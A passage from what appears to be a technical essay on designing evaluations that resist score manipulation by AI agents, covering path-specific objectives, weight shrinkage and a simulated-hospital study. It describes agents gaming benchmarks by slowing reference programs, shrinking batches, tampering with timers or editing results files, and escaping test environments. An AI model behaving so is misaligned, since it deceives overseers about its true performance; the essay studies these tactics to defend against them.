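The reference action a₀ might be to submit the original program unchanged. Suppose the agent's program takes 80 milliseconds and slows the reference program from 100 milliseconds to 160. The ordinary objective gives a speedup of 160/80 = 2.0. The path-specific objective uses the 100 milliseconds that the reference program would have taken under a₀, so it gives 100/80 = 1.25.

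If the covariate also affects the outcome, the evaluator has to hold it fixed when measuring the outcome too. For example, if an agent cuts a batch from 64 inputs to 16, the evaluator needs the program's running time on all 64 to compute the path-specific score. The evaluator can often measure this by rerunning the program with the batch size locked at 64.

Rerunning can't show how good an answer would have been at the reference length, so the evaluator has to estimate it. Length-controlled AlpacaEval makes such an estimate when it sets the length difference to zero, and the truncation attack succeeded because the estimate was wrong. A path-specific objective is therefore only as reliable as the evaluator's model of how the covariate affects the result. Like the length corrections, it also withholds credit for good uses of the covariate. It removes only the incentive to manipulate the covariate,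 so an agent may still slow a reference program by accident.

Protecting one covariate can also push agents towards other ways of raising their scores. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated hospitals that could exaggerate diagnoses, turn patients away, delay treatment or change how much effort they made. When audits stopped the exaggeration, the hospitals' selection of simple cases more than doubled. The simulated hospitals followed fixed behavioural formulas, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real ones. But the response is plausible, because auditing diagnoses makes complex patients less profitable without making simple ones less attractive.

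Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better rules. The best one eliminated exaggerated diagnoses and halved the number of patients turned away. However, the search could also edit parts of the hospitals' decision formulas, including how they chose diagnosis codes. A real administrator could not change those formulas, so this is weak evidence that better rules alone would solve the problem.

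An AI agent that can no longer alter the baseline might tamper with the timer instead. An evaluator who secures a covariate should therefore check whether outcome tampering has increased.

### When manipulation becomes cheaper

A more capable agent may find it easier to manipulate the same covariate. The error formula can show what happens to a rule that the evaluator set for a less capable agent. Suppose h was 2 when the evaluator chose the rule. One evaluator kept the full weight and deducted 0.5, and another made no deduction but reduced the weight to 0.77, the best value for that cost. As h falls, the excess errors become:

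| h | Flat deduction set for h = 2 | Shrinkage set for h = 2 | Shrinkage chosen again at each h | Covariate dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.47 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20.25 | 8.89 | 0.66 | 1 |

The flat deduction is best at first and still beats fixed shrinkage when the difficulty of manipulation, h, halves. But once h has fallen to about a third of its original level, both old rules are worse than ignoring the covariate. The error grows faster as h falls because halving h doubles the inflation, and the error depends on the square of the inflation the rule fails to remove.

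Kaur and colleagues' upper limit on the damage from misestimating manipulation costs grows with the fourth power of the weights, so halving a weight makes the rule up to 16 times less sensitive to a fall in those costs. If an evaluator drops a covariate, the cost of manipulating it no longer matters. Evaluators therefore have more reason to drop a covariate when they expect agents to progress rapidly.

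Choosing the weight again for each new agent keeps the error below 1, but the best weight shrinks from 0.77 to 0.25 as h falls from 2 to 0.2. If h kept falling, the weight would approach zero and the rule would barely correct for real differences. This approach also assumes that the evaluator measures each new agent's h before relying on the rule.

Comparing old and new agents is even harder. Suppose one agent has an h of 2 and another has an h of 0.2. At full weight, manipulation gives the second agent an undeserved lead of 4.5, and a flat deduction doesn't change that. Cutting the weight to a quarter reduces the lead to 0.28 but also removes three-quarters of the correction for circumstances.

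Some manipulation has a fixed cost, as when an agent can edit a results file. Suppose an agent can shift a covariate by up to 4 for a total cost of 1. It will make the full shift whenever the weight exceeds 0.25, and none below that. If a more capable agent can do it for 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.025, so the evaluator would have to cut the weight tenfold to deter manipulation. With the steadily rising cost in the earlier examples, a tenfold fall in h requires only about a threefold cut to keep inflation constant.

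Independent measurement resists manipulation better because an agent gains nothing from changing a number that the evaluator doesn't use. However, an agent that learns to break out of its test environment might reach the machine that times the reference or the file that stores the result, and could then change the covariate that the evaluator does use.
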